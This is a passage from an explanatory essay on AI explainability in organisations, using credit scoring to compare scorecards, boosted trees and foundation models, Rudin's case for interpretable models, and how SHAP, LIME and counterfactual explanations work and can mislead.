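# Explainability in organisations: how model complexity, user expertise and stakeholder needs limit AI transparency

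## What explaining an AI system means, and why it can fail

Explainability is the extent to which someone can give a particular person reasons for an AI system's outputs, for a particular purpose. Organisations now use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a medical test, and the people involved often want to know the reasons for those decisions. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops methods for providing them.

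A bank might use a model to estimate from applicants' data how likely they are to default on a loan, and turn down anyone whose estimated risk is too high. A rejected applicant wants to know why. So does the loan officer, who has to deliver the news and may have the power to overrule the score. The data scientist who built the model wants to know whether a fault in the data produced the result. The bank's model validator, who checks models independently of the people who build them, and its supervisor, the public authority that oversees banks, want to know whether the model is sound across thousands of applications. All five are stakeholders, meaning those who build, run, use or check a system or are affected by its decisions, and an explanation that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

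### From a scorecard to a language model

A model in this sense is a formula that turns inputs into an output. In machine learning, a computer sets the formula's numbers, called parameters, by fitting them to past cases. Here, those cases are old loans that borrowers did or did not repay.

The simplest credit models are scorecards. Germany's best-known credit bureau introduced a new one on 17 March 2026, according to BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score*. SCHUFA adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999, so the whole model has the form

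score = p₁(x₁) + p₂(x₂) + … + p₁₂(x₁₂),

where each x is one fact about a person and each p is a short table of points. One of the facts is the age of the person's oldest credit card. SCHUFA gives 24 points to someone with no card, none to someone whose first card is less than six months old, then 14, then between 23 and 59 over the first five years, 74 at ten years and 81 at fifteen. That is ten numbers. If the other eleven tables are about as long, the model holds some 120. Anyone with the table can work out that a first credit card costs 24 points on this criterion at once, and that it costs everybody the same, because the score is a plain sum.

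Many lenders use gradient-boosted decision trees, which are more complex than a scorecard. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests (is the address less than a year old? is there a past default?) that ends in a number. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up the results. Boosted trees are often the strongest machine-learning benchmark in credit risk, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), although linear and logistic models, close relatives of the scorecard, remain the reference for regulators and industry. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 financial firms, found that gradient boosting accounted for 32% of AI use cases, more than any other type of model.

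A modest boosted model might have 500 trees with four levels of tests each, for a total of 7,500 tests and 8,000 end values. The inputs also interact, so the effect of one depends on the values of others. A recent home move might lower the score of an applicant who has just changed jobs but make no difference to one with ten years at the same employer. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, 220 triples and 495 sets of four, and a tree with four levels can combine the inputs in any of these sets. Nobody can read off such a model how much a first credit card lowers the score, because the answer varies from one applicant to the next.

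The scorecard and the boosted trees at least start from inputs with a plain meaning. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such inputs with raw data, in which a single pixel or word is of no use on its own. Some credit models now take in raw data too. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the digital bank Nubank that has the same kind of architecture as GPT language models and works directly on customers' transactions. It turns each transaction into a string of tokens, the units that a language model processes: one for money in or out, one for the size band of the amount, three for the date, and several for the text of the description. The researchers trained it on about 500 billion tokens to predict the next token in a customer's history, and then tuned it to predict default. Before producing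 a score, the model summarises the customer as an embedding, a list of numbers that no one at the bank defined. Nubank gained 1.25%, in relative terms, on a standard measure of how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones, and the model serves more than 100 million people.

PRAGMA, a comparable family of banking models, ranges from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, according to *CADENCE* (2026). The leading general-purpose language models, which a bank might use to summarise an application or draft the refusal letter, are much larger and accept any text as input.

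### What counts as an explanation

An interpretable model is one whose workings a person can follow, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree. What makes a model easy to follow depends on the domain. Rudin and colleagues point out that a good model for tabular data usually relies on few inputs, whereas an image classifier that used only a few pixels would not help anyone understand its decisions. A black box is a model whose decision logic people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) treats opacity as relative to the person, so a model that its developer can follow can still be a black box to a loan officer.

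If the model is a black box, the bank has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. The most common kind, feature attribution, gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known feature attribution methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant had owed €2,000 less. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also distinguish post-hoc methods from interpretable models, and prefer interpretable models where feasible. Unlike an interpretable model, which is its own explanation, a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and can be wrong about it.

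Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as an applicant's refusal, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, which is closer to what a validator needs. Moving from one to the other is easy for a scorecard, because the same points table applies to everyone. It is risky for boosted trees, because if inputs interact, a factor that led to one refusal may be harmless in the next application. Banks use both kinds. Of the firms in the Bank of England survey that already used AI, 72% ranked features by their general importance and 64% used Shapley-based attributions, which include SHAP.

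Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, regardless of whether anyone understands the explanation. An explanation can be faithful but no help to the applicant, like a printout of all 500 trees, or easy to understand but possibly false, like "Your income was too low". Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a readable approximation of COMPAS in which race was an important variable. Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica then wrongly inferred that race was important in COMPAS itself, which was a different model.

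A faithful, clear explanation can still fail if it is uninformative. If the bank writes that it refused the loan because the applicant's score fell below the cut-off, the explanation is true, but the applicant already knew it. An informative explanation rules out some ways the model could behave that its prediction alone leaves open. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly call faithfulness necessary in most cases but insufficient, since a correct explanation may be too coarse to give any insight.

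People also use explanations for different purposes. The loan officer's aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. The applicant may want recourse, meaning something they can do to get a different decision in future, or may want to contest the decision already made. A counterfactual about debt helps with recourse but does little for an applicant who believes the bank has the wrong debt on file.

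### A young field with unsettled terms

Early AI programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing blood infections, used handwritten rules and could display the ones behind a diagnosis. Models that learn from data have no such list to display. Researchers were trying to extract rules from trained neural networks by the 1990s. The US defence research agency DARPA later set up a programme whose definition of explainable AI (XAI) called for techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, counted publications and found that interest in XAI spread through the research community only from 2017.

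Most of the effort since then has gone into methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve and 11% included a study with users. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of only 25, but the imbalance is far too large for that to matter. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of these methods. Fifteen had trouble explaining the results to end users, and fifteen did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.

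Interpretability and explainability have no settled definitions. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as the active steps that clarify its workings for a given audience. Researchers who study organisations can mean nearly the reverse. For Rinta-Kahila, Asadi Someh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability*, explainability is the technical traceability of the model, and interpretability is whether a particular stakeholder can make sense of it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) links interpretability to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why. Of the 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 thought the words were interchangeable, and Zhong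 (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the usage inconsistent. As a result, a validator who asks a vendor for an "interpretable" model might receive a points table, or a black box with charts that loan officers find easy to read, and the vendor could cite a published definition for either.

### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why algorithmic systems can be opaque to people, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates. An organisation may keep the system secret. People may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, since reading code is a specialist skill. Or the system may be too large and complex for people to reason about, because a computer can optimise over far more dimensions than a person can think about. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell wanted to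 match each form of opacity to the remedies that could work on it.

Even if the bank published its boosted trees online, the applicant could not read the file. The data scientist could read it, but could not hold all 15,500 numbers in mind.

Even a published scorecard can leave people puzzled. The German credit bureau SCHUFA calls its new score the world's first completely transparent one. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses cases that people brought to advice centres between March and May 2026. Some could not tell which factors had lowered their score or how to raise it. One asked what their flat had to do with their finances. SCHUFA's answer is that people who have moved recently are statistically more likely to have payment trouble. A points table shows how the score is calculated but does not give that reason, let alone one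 the customer would accept as fair. vzbv drew on especially striking cases, so its analysis cannot show how common the difficulty is. Some of the complaints were also about ordinary non-disclosure, because SCHUFA had answered letters only in general terms or not at all.

Now suppose the bank tackles the lack of knowledge instead. Data scientists tend to have AI expertise, which is knowledge of how models work, while loan officers tend to have domain expertise, which is knowledge of the subject, here lending. Say the bank trains its loan officers in statistics and the applicant hires a statistician. Secrecy still stops the statistician. *Credit Scores* (2024) compared its own default model with a widely used conventional credit score, but the researchers did not know exactly which attributes went into that score, because the law requires disclosure only of its basic features. Complexity also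 remains a barrier. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who are competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to in practice because it has so many weights and connections.

Finally, if the bank removes the complexity by going back to a scorecard of 120 numbers but keeps it secret, the applicant still learns nothing. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) describes New York City's school admissions lottery, which combines priority rules with random numbers in a process that officials do not disclose to parents, citing trade secrets and the fear that parents would game it. If the bank does show the scorecard to a loan officer with no training in statistics, the officer may mistake correlations for causes and tell the applicant that moving house makes people default.

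Complexity is also partly a choice because, as Cofone and Strandburg note, the decision-maker picks the algorithm. They add that an organisation can disclose a model's objectives and training data even if nobody can follow how the model works. They therefore advise against taking claims of technical opacity at face value.

Secrecy can also prevent the bank from learning how its model works. Many organisations are deployers, meaning they use an AI system in their own work, and they buy that system from an outside supplier, or provider. In the Bank of England survey, a third of AI use cases came from third parties. In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The survey attributes the partial understanding largely to third-party models. A validator at a bank that buys its model may know little more about how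 it works than the applicant does.

The five people therefore face different obstacles. A data scientist working on the bank's own model mainly faces complexity. The supervisor may be able to demand documents that the applicant will never see, but needs staff who can understand them. The applicant usually faces secrecy, unfamiliar mathematics and complexity together. How much transparency each of them can get in practice depends on the models that banks use, the methods available for explaining them, what the bank can afford, and what it is willing or obliged to disclose.

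## Whether accurate models have to be hard to understand

If a bank could replace its boosted trees with a scorecard without losing accuracy, it would have little reason to keep a model that nobody can follow. Many people assume that it would lose some accuracy. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) formulate this assumption as the claim that, for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa.

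The claim that accurate models have to be hard to understand is plausible, because the properties that make a model flexible also make it hard to follow. Crook and colleagues point to a model's size, the kind of representations it uses, and the way its inputs interact. For example, boosted trees can count a home move only for applicants who have just changed jobs, whereas a points table has to treat every move alike, so it will misjudge some applicants.

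*The Price of Interpretability* (2019) turns the claim into an optimisation problem. Let c(m) be the error of a model m, and let L(m) measure how hard the model is to read, for example by counting the splits in a tree. For each ceiling ℓ on difficulty, find the model that

minimises c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

As ℓ rises, the lowest achievable error can only fall or stay level, because a higher limit still allows every model that the lower one did. A bank that stops at a low ℓ to keep its model interpretable may therefore accept some extra error. If the curve is already flat at twelve short points tables, the bank loses no accuracy by stopping there. The dispute is about how often that happens.

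### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Duke University computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models have to be hard to understand. Her claim is mainly about structured data whose inputs are meaningful on their own, such as age or number of missed payments. When such data is well prepared, neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than a short list of rules or a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

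One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict reoffending, which takes more than 130 factors as input. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules for the same task. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everybody else. COMPAS and the CORELS list had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. This comparison is weaker evidence about complexity than it seems, because Rudin also notes that COMPAS would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The more relevant finding is that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending about as well as interpretable ones do.

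When Rudin's team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. But by reading the models, the team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was produced, and fixing these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin concludes that comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset misses much of the value of interpretability.

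Complexity can also reduce accuracy in daily use. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and a form has 130 entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. CORELS looks for the rule list that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ = 0.01, the algorithm keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, so the algorithm uses theorems to eliminate most of them, and it solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Rudin adds that many organisations have no analysts trained to build such models.

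### Many equally good models

Why should an accurate simple model exist at all? Rudin's answer relies on an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in a family F whose loss on the training data is within a small margin θ of the best:

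Rashomon set = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ loss(best model in F) + θ }.

Suppose the loss is the share of wrong predictions, θ is 0.01, and the bank's best model gets 20% of past loans wrong. Every model that gets at most 21% wrong is then in the set.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the family that belong to the Rashomon set. If 1% of a family of 100,000 models are in the set, 526 models drawn at random have about a 0.5% chance (0.99⁵²⁶) of all missing it. If only 0.1% are in the set, it takes 5,156 draws to be as sure of including one. In the first case, if the family contains 526 simple models, scattered through it as evenly as a random sample, at least one of them is almost certain to be nearly as accurate as the best model.

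Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample. Their more general theorem replaces the random draw with the assumptions that the loss changes smoothly from one model to the next and that a simple model lies close to every good complex one. That last assumption is close to what the bank wanted to find out, and the researchers accept that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. Rudin and colleagues recommend an easier test as a rule of thumb, which is running several different kinds of algorithm on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a simple model is worth the effort.

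Lending data are good candidates for simple models because repayment depends partly on chance events that an application form can't record, such as a later job loss. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how such randomness leads to simple models. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured loss vary more between samples, so flexible models do worse on new cases than on the cases they were fitted to. An analyst who tests on held-back data notices this and moves to a simpler family of models. In that family, a larger share of the models is close to the best, and this share is called the Rashomon ratio. When the researchers added noise to the outcomes in four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. They also checked whether simpler families have larger Rashomon ratios on 19 datasets.

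A large Rashomon set also has a drawback for applicants, because equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. One model may reject an applicant whom another would have accepted, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of the first model would not reveal this.

Rudin is a co-author of all this work on Rashomon sets, and the main criticism comes from outside the group. Crook and colleagues see no independent reason to believe that the sets are large in every domain, or that large ones contain simple models. They also point out that a large enough decision tree is unreadable, and that a simple model may exist but take too long to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. They therefore restate the trade-off between accuracy and explainability for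 a fixed amount of development time. Given more time, a team may improve both, although it could also spend that time on explaining a black box. For a bank with a deadline and three data scientists, this version describes the actual decision better than the claim that the trade-off always holds or the claim that it is a myth.

### How an additive model makes a prediction

Some models sit between the scorecard and the boosted trees. A generalised additive model (GAM) gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

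log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ).

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of default. β₀ is a fixed starting value. A scorecard has the same form, with a table of points in place of each curve. The model can also include terms for chosen pairs of inputs, f(xᵢ, xⱼ), which a reader can view as coloured maps.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves with gradient boosting, but lets each small tree use only one input. Training fits a small tree to the current errors using only debt, then another using time at the address, then another using time in the job, and repeats this cycle many times. Because the debt trees depend on nothing else, they add up to a single curve. A model made of thousands of trees can therefore be drawn as one chart per input, plus one for each pair.

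Suppose a bank's EBM uses three inputs and one pair, and has learned the values below for a particular applicant. The numbers are invented.

| Term | Applicant's value | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | – | −3.0 |
| Debt as a share of income | 45% | +0.9 |
| Time at current address | 5 months | +0.3 |
| Time in current job | 6 months | +0.2 |
| New address and new job together | both | +0.4 |
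| Total | | −1.2 |

A total of −1.2 corresponds to a default probability of 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. Without the pair term for a new address and a new job, the total would be −1.6 and the probability 17%. If the bank refuses anyone above 20%, that combination led to the refusal, and the loan officer can see this in the table. The model calculates its prediction from these same contributions, so the explanation is necessarily faithful to the model.

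### What the comparisons found

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises an earlier comparison of simple and black-box models on nearly 100 benchmark classification datasets, where a model assigns each case to a category. On almost 70% of them, a simple model could replace the black box with no loss of accuracy. That supports Rudin for most datasets, but on about three in ten the simple model was less accurate.

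That study classified models as explainable by their type. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, a study of machine learning for public policy, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) instead asked people how explainable the models were. Crook and colleagues cite it for the view that the relationship between accuracy and explainability is more complicated than a fixed trade-off.

The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies between datasets. *XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) compares XGBoost, a widely used version of gradient boosting, with two simpler models on seven datasets, using macro F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of the model's assignments to it that are correct with the share of its true members that the model finds. Macro F1 is the average over the categories, and a perfect score is 1. The last column below shows XGBoost's score minus that of the better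 simple model.

| Dataset | Cases | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.015 |
| Bank customers leaving | 10,000 | 0.750 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.015 |
| Income (Adult) | 48,842 | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam email | 4,601 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
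| Forest cover (Covertype) | 581,012 | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
| Gesture phases | 9,873 | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

On the German credit data, logistic regression scores almost as well as XGBoost, and a difference of 0.015 on 1,000 loans is too small to support much of a conclusion. On the forest cover data, logistic regression scores about half as much as XGBoost, but a decision tree makes up most of the difference. The tree does worse than logistic regression on the credit data, so a bank that tries one simple model and gets poor results has learned little about simple models in general. The gap to XGBoost is at most 0.036 on the four datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, which is the kind of question a lender asks, and larger on the three with several categories, though seven datasets are too few to establish a rule.

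In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) looked at which interpretable model to choose. They ran nine methods on 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a quantity, and seven on 79 yes-or-no classification datasets. They count these as sixteen methods, although four appear in both groups. For each method and dataset, they tuned the settings, tested on four splits of the data, and repeated the test on data whose outcomes were distributed differently from those in the training data. This took more than 700,000 training runs.

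In regression, the models fell into a clear order, with EBMs first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, came next, along with a neural version of the additive model and a linear model with added powers and products of the inputs. Plain linear models and single trees were among the weakest. The top three kept their places when the data distribution changed.

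In classification, EBMs had only a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple method that treats the inputs as independent) did badly, and the other models' results overlapped too much to rank reliably. The researchers also tried to use a dataset's properties, such as its size and how far its categories overlap, to predict which method would perform best. This worked for regression but not for classification. Deciding whether to grant a loan is a classification problem, so the bank has to try several models on its own data.

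The benchmark included an algorithm that searches for provably optimal small decision trees. Its trees had far fewer nodes than ordinary ones and were nearly as accurate, but they took roughly a hundred times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this extra training time an interpretability tax. It was modest here because they capped each final training run at five minutes. It would matter little to a bank that refits its credit model a few times a year, but it would matter to a firm that retrains every hour on millions of records. The benchmark included no black-box models, so it cannot measure how much accuracy any of these models loses by comparison.

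### Tabular foundation models

Most of these comparisons used boosted trees or older neural networks as the black box. Tabular foundation models have since set a higher standard for accuracy. The first, TabPFN, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Its developers trained it on millions of artificial tables. The bank supplies its past loans together with the new application, and the model returns a prediction in one pass, without being fitted to the bank's data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) reports that the first version could handle 1,000 past cases. TabPFN-2.5 handles 50,000 and matches combinations of models that take four hours to tune. A rival, TabICL, accepts up to 500,000.

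*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ranks six models by average error on small regression datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 cases and ten inputs. TabPFN had a mean rank of 1.63, an EBM 2.26 and XGBoost 3.30. On data of this size, the interpretable EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, the black box that banks commonly use, but behind TabPFN, a newer black box. The ranks do not measure how large the differences in error were.

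Jia and colleagues used TabPFN, a black box, to choose which inputs the EBM in that test would combine. The standard procedure picks pairs one at a time according to how much each reduces the remaining error. They instead fitted TabPFN to the data, used a post-hoc method to detect which inputs it combined for each case, and gave the EBM the four combinations that came up most often. These could include groups of three, which the standard procedure cannot find. They used TabPFN only during development, so the finished model was still a sum of charts.

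Miftachov and colleagues changed the foundation model itself. They replaced its last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes:

prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ,

where each y is 1 if a past borrower defaulted and 0 otherwise, and the weights add up to 1. A loan officer could list the past borrowers who counted most towards a refusal and compare their files with the applicant's. On 55 datasets the altered model performed on par with existing foundation models. The network still decides which borrowers count as similar, though, and that part remains as opaque as before. The officer can see whom the model compared the applicant with, but not why.

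### Whether people can read interpretable models

All these results assume that people can read the models classed as interpretable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, disputes this for additive models, arguing that the curves an EBM learns are often too jagged for a practitioner to interpret or to check against what is known about the subject. In a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*, the curves for age and fare rose and fell irregularly. A credit model with such a curve might rate an applicant whose debts are 41% of income as riskier than one whose debts are 43%, and a loan officer could see this on the chart but would be unable to explain it.

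The number of charts is a problem too. The default setting in Koike's tests allows five times as many pairs as inputs. A typical scorecard has twelve inputs, so this setting would allow 60 of the 66 possible pairs. With one chart for each pair and one for each input, that makes 72 charts.

Koike's alternative allows only smooth shapes. Each component is a single hill or valley over two inputs, and the main tests used fifteen components. For predicting bicycle rentals, the typical error was 66.0, compared with 99.8 for an EBM without pairs and 49.4 for an EBM with pairs. For house prices, the smooth model did worse than both. A trade-off between accuracy and readability thus reappears among interpretable models. However, Koike's only evidence of readability is plots, and nobody tested whether users understood the smooth shapes better.

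The XNNTAB model, a neural network whose last step is a plain sum of learned features, raises a similar doubt. The researchers can describe most of these features with short rules of two or three conditions, and they class the model as fully interpretable. It scored 0.700 on the German credit data and 0.878 on forest cover. But to follow one prediction, a reader has to look at an average of 19 active features for a credit applicant and 115 for a patch of forest. Rudin's own limit for what people can handle at once is seven items, give or take two.

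Billa and colleagues counted nodes and coefficients within each family of models instead of measuring interpretability, because they held that no objective measure of it works across families. In such benchmarks, "interpretable" therefore describes a type of model whose calculation a person could trace with enough patience. SCHUFA's customers had a points table, which is about as traceable as a model can be, but some still could not tell how to raise their score.

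### Images, text and other raw inputs

Rudin's objection is strongest when the input variables are already meaningful. INSEAD Knowledge acknowledges that black boxes may be more accurate for images, audio and video, and are sometimes the only feasible option. To explain why, Crook and colleagues describe how researchers spent decades designing features for images and language by hand and feeding them to simple models, which never performed adequately. Neural networks succeeded once they had enough data and computing power to learn their own features. Almost anyone can recognise a face or a badly formed sentence, but nobody has managed to write down how in terms of pixels or tokens. After so many attempts, Crook and colleagues think simple models are unlikely ever to pick up the patterns these tasks require.

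Rudin accepts that deep learning brought large gains in computer vision, but argues that researchers can build some interpretability into these networks without losing accuracy, for example by basing their predictions on similar past cases. Like the weighted average of past borrowers, such a network would be less interpretable than a scorecard.

Lenders use both kinds of data. An application form with a dozen meaningful entries is the kind Rudin has in mind, and a bank using one should at least try an additive model before settling for a black box. Nubank's model reads raw transactions, and this less transparent approach improved the bank's measure of how well it ranks borrowers by 1.25%. Another bank could have analysts turn the same kind of transactions into readable inputs, such as the number of months in which a customer was overdrawn, but it would miss any pattern that nobody thought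 to define. Whether a 1.25% gain is worth an unreadable model depends on the size of the loan book and on who will demand reasons. A scorecard can't replace a language model that summarises applications or drafts refusal letters, and any explanation of that model's behaviour has to come from outside it.

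## What post-hoc explanations reveal about complex models

A bank that keeps its boosted trees can still run them on any application, including invented ones. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods use this to score altered versions of an application, then reduce the scores to a short explanation, such as twelve numbers or one suggested change. The boosted model in the earlier example contains 15,500 numbers, so many different models could produce the same short explanation. How much a loan officer or an applicant can learn from it depends on how differently those models behave.

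### How LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals work

LIME replaces the bank's model with a simple one that is roughly right near a single applicant. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the bank's model on each, and looks for the weighted sum of the inputs that comes closest to the resulting scores. It chooses the weights w that minimise

average over the copies z of (score(z) − w·z)² + λ × (sum of the squared weights),

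where w·z is the weighted sum and λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. Copies that closely resemble the original application count most. The output is the list of weights. A weight of −0.01 for debt means that, for applicants much like this one, the score falls by about 0.01 with each extra percentage point of debt. The copies are random, so a second run can produce different weights. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP over repeated runs.

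SHAP starts from the gap between the applicant's score and a baseline, and divides that gap among the inputs. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. Let v(S) be the model's score when the inputs in the set S have the applicant's values and all the others have stand-in values. With n inputs, the attribution of input j is

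φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The last bracket is the change in the score when input j switches from its stand-in to the applicant's value. The fraction is the share of all possible switching orders in which exactly the inputs in S go before j. The attribution is therefore the average effect of switching input j over all orders, and the attributions add up to the whole gap. Twelve inputs form 4,096 sets, so SHAP software often works from a sample of them.

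A model with twelve inputs cannot run on seven, so someone has to choose the stand-in values. The bank can take them from one reference applicant, average over past applicants in general, or average only over past applicants who share the values in S. The most widely used SHAP software averages over past applicants in general. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this gives the same attributions as averaging over those who share the values in S only if the inputs are statistically independent. Income and debt are not independent, so the software can pair a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. The attributions then depend partly on how the model scores an unrealistic application.

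A counterfactual method searches for a changed application that gets the other decision. Ideally it finds the smallest change v for which

decision(x + v) ≠ decision(x),

where x is the original application. To compare changes, the bank has to decide how much debt counts as much as, say, a year in a job. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call the true minimum a strong counterfactual, because it guarantees that no smaller change would reverse the decision. Practical software gives no such guarantee. It searches until it comes across some nearby application with the other decision, which Günther and colleagues call a weak counterfactual. The applicant can't tell the difference, because either kind reads "The bank would have approved the loan if you had owed €2,000 less."

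### Two models behind one explanation

An invented example shows how much about a model an attribution can leave unexplained. A bank's model takes two inputs, income and debt, and gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.38. It refuses an applicant who scores 0.10 and explains the refusal with SHAP, using a reference applicant who scores 0.50 as the source of stand-in values. The last column of the table is for a second model, which only adds up a contribution from each input.

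| Income | Debt | Bank's model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Applicant's | Reference | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| Reference | Applicant's | 0.35 | 0.275 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With two inputs there are only two switching orders, and each counts for half. In the bank's model, switching income first lowers the score from 0.50 to 0.40, and switching it second lowers the score from 0.35 to 0.10. The attributions are

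income: ½ × (0.40 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.10 − 0.35) = −0.175

debt: ½ × (0.35 − 0.50) + ½ × (0.10 − 0.40) = −0.225.

The attributions add up to −0.40, the full drop from 0.50 to 0.10. The additive model has the same attributions because it always subtracts 0.175 for income and 0.225 for debt.

The applicant now asks whether paying the debt down to the reference level would be enough. This would raise the score to 0.40 in the bank's model, enough for approval, but only to 0.325 in the additive model, where the bank would refuse again. A loan officer who has the two attributions but not the table cannot tell which answer is right. The attributions were calculated correctly, but low income and high debt are much worse together than separately in the bank's model, and SHAP splits that joint effect between the two inputs without recording that it exists. The officer could settle the question by running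 the model again with the lower debt.

### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther and colleagues turn this problem into a general test. Someone who receives an explanation starts with a set of models the bank might be using, for example all decision trees with at most three levels. The applicant's score rules out every model that would have given a different score. The explanation may then rule out more of them. An explanation is informative if it makes the remaining set less complex.

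They measure the complexity of a set of models by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the set can fit pure noise. If a coin toss labels each applicant in a sample +1 or −1, some model in the set will have the outputs that agree best with these random labels. The Rademacher complexity is this best agreement, averaged over many samples and tosses. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the complexity is 0 for a set containing a single model, because its hits and misses cancel out on average, and 1 for a set that can reproduce any pattern of labels.

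Counting the models that an explanation excludes would be a worse test. A gradient explanation, for example, lists how steeply the score changes with each input. A decision tree's score moves in steps, so its slope is zero for almost every applicant. Learning that the slope is zero excludes trees with a step exactly at this applicant's values, but the remaining trees can fit random labels just as well as before. The explanation is faithful and excludes infinitely many models, but it gives no useful information about how the bank treats anyone else.

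The results depend on how much the recipient already knows about the model. The table includes a fourth method, the anchor. An anchor consists of a rule, such as "debt above 40% of income and less than a year in the job", and the share of applicants matching the rule who get the same decision.

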